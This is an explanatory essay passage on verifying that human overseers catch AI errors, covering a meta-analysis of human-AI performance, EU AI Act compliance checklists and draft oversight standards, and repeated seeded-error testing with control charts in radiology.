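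In a later review, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in their earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g of 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g of −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so we can't tell from most of the experiments whether the person added anything to what the AI could do without them.

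The new review also links explanations to larger gains over people working alone, whereas the earlier one found no significant effect. This is weak evidence that explanations help people find errors, because people might gain just as much if explanations persuaded them to follow a very accurate AI more often. Online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, which is another reason to test an interface on its real users. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory, and they checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process.

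### Showing compliance with the law

Whether oversight works will also be a legal question under the AI Act. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems state that adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The provider therefore still has to show that people can oversee the system effectively.

A checklist is the cheaper way to test whether a design helps people find errors. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways to verify them. For oversight, these include confirming that users can turn AI functions on and off and that the organisation has documented its oversight arrangements. An interface could pass both checks even if radiologists missed every silent error. Another item is whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary.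 This is much closer to the law's purpose, but an auditor can't verify it without watching people deal with errors.

In their 2025 paper on compliance, Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist and adding an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear result. It would be sensible to use the checklist for things an auditor can see, such as a working stop button, and to require a test for any claim that people will notice errors. They also warn that an organisation can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. This would be harder if the organisation had to state its pass mark before the test, for example that radiologists must catch 75 percent of the bleeds the AI misses without flagging more than 10 percent of its correct results.

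Small companies may not be able to afford such studies. The provider could run the large comparison once, and each employer could then run a shorter test with its own staff. The provider's result alone would not be enough, because a hospital with half the staff may have a very different detection rate with the same interface.

Standards could settle which tests count. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, harmonised standards turn legal requirements into technical specifications that help providers demonstrate compliance. The one on human oversight is still a draft, which the German standards institute published in English as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August 2026, for public comment until 7 October. Its table of contents lists clauses on testing for automation bias, the time available to react, overload and the review of oversight assignments. These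 are the right subjects, but a clause on testing will achieve little unless it requires providers to test people on outputs that are wrong.

BSI's draft *AI trustworthiness framework. Part 3* applies mainly to organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to its web page. It also has a separate clause on measures for employers and other deployers to carry out, which matters because they set the workload and choose the overseers.

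The European standards bodies have a faster procedure for AI standards, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. It lets them skip the formal vote after a positive public enquiry and leave the comments for the next version. If they use it for the oversight standard, a weak testing clause could remain in force until the standard is revised. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how these standards are developed.

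Organisations that want advice before the harmonised standards are ready have two other sources. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), offers practical interim recommendations on oversight. The second source is an international standard, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems*, which was nearing publication in June 2026. It covers the whole life of an AI system and all types of organisation, but it provides guidance, so following it would not prove that overseers catch errors.

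### Testing again as people and models change

A test result applies to one version of the AI and one group of people. Langer and colleagues leave open how often to repeat a test, but mention system updates and staff changes as possible reasons to do so. A hospital could run a short test with seeded errors before each update goes live, and repeat it when the workload, the interface or much of the staff changes.

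An update that improves the AI can still make overseers less effective. If the new version no longer makes the obvious errors, the remaining ones may be harder to see, and the seeded errors from the old version will be too easy to find. The team should keep adding recent errors to the seeded set.

Radiologists' ability to find the tool's errors can change gradually. Gaube and colleagues warn that using AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, and cite a 2025 study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. To detect such a decline, the hospital can have radiologists read a few scans with known findings without the tool every few months and compare the results with earlier ones.

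If overseers start catching a smaller share of errors, the team needs to know whether the overseers or the AI's errors have changed. It can test overseers on two sets of seeded errors, one drawn from a large fixed pool and one from the AI's latest mistakes, with no one seeing the same case twice. If detection falls on both sets, that suggests people are checking less well, perhaps because they are busier. If it falls only on the recent set, that suggests the AI has begun to make errors that the interface doesn't expose.

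With 200 seeded errors a month and a usual detection rate of 70 percent, the lower limit on a control chart would be about 60 percent. If the true rate fell to 60 percent, the chart would signal the drop in roughly every second month. The hospital should not use the chart this way for individual radiologists, because each would meet only 20 of those errors and the standard error would be about 10 points. The hospital should decide in advance what it will do after a signal, such as bringing back the second reader or the previous version of the tool while it looks for the cause.
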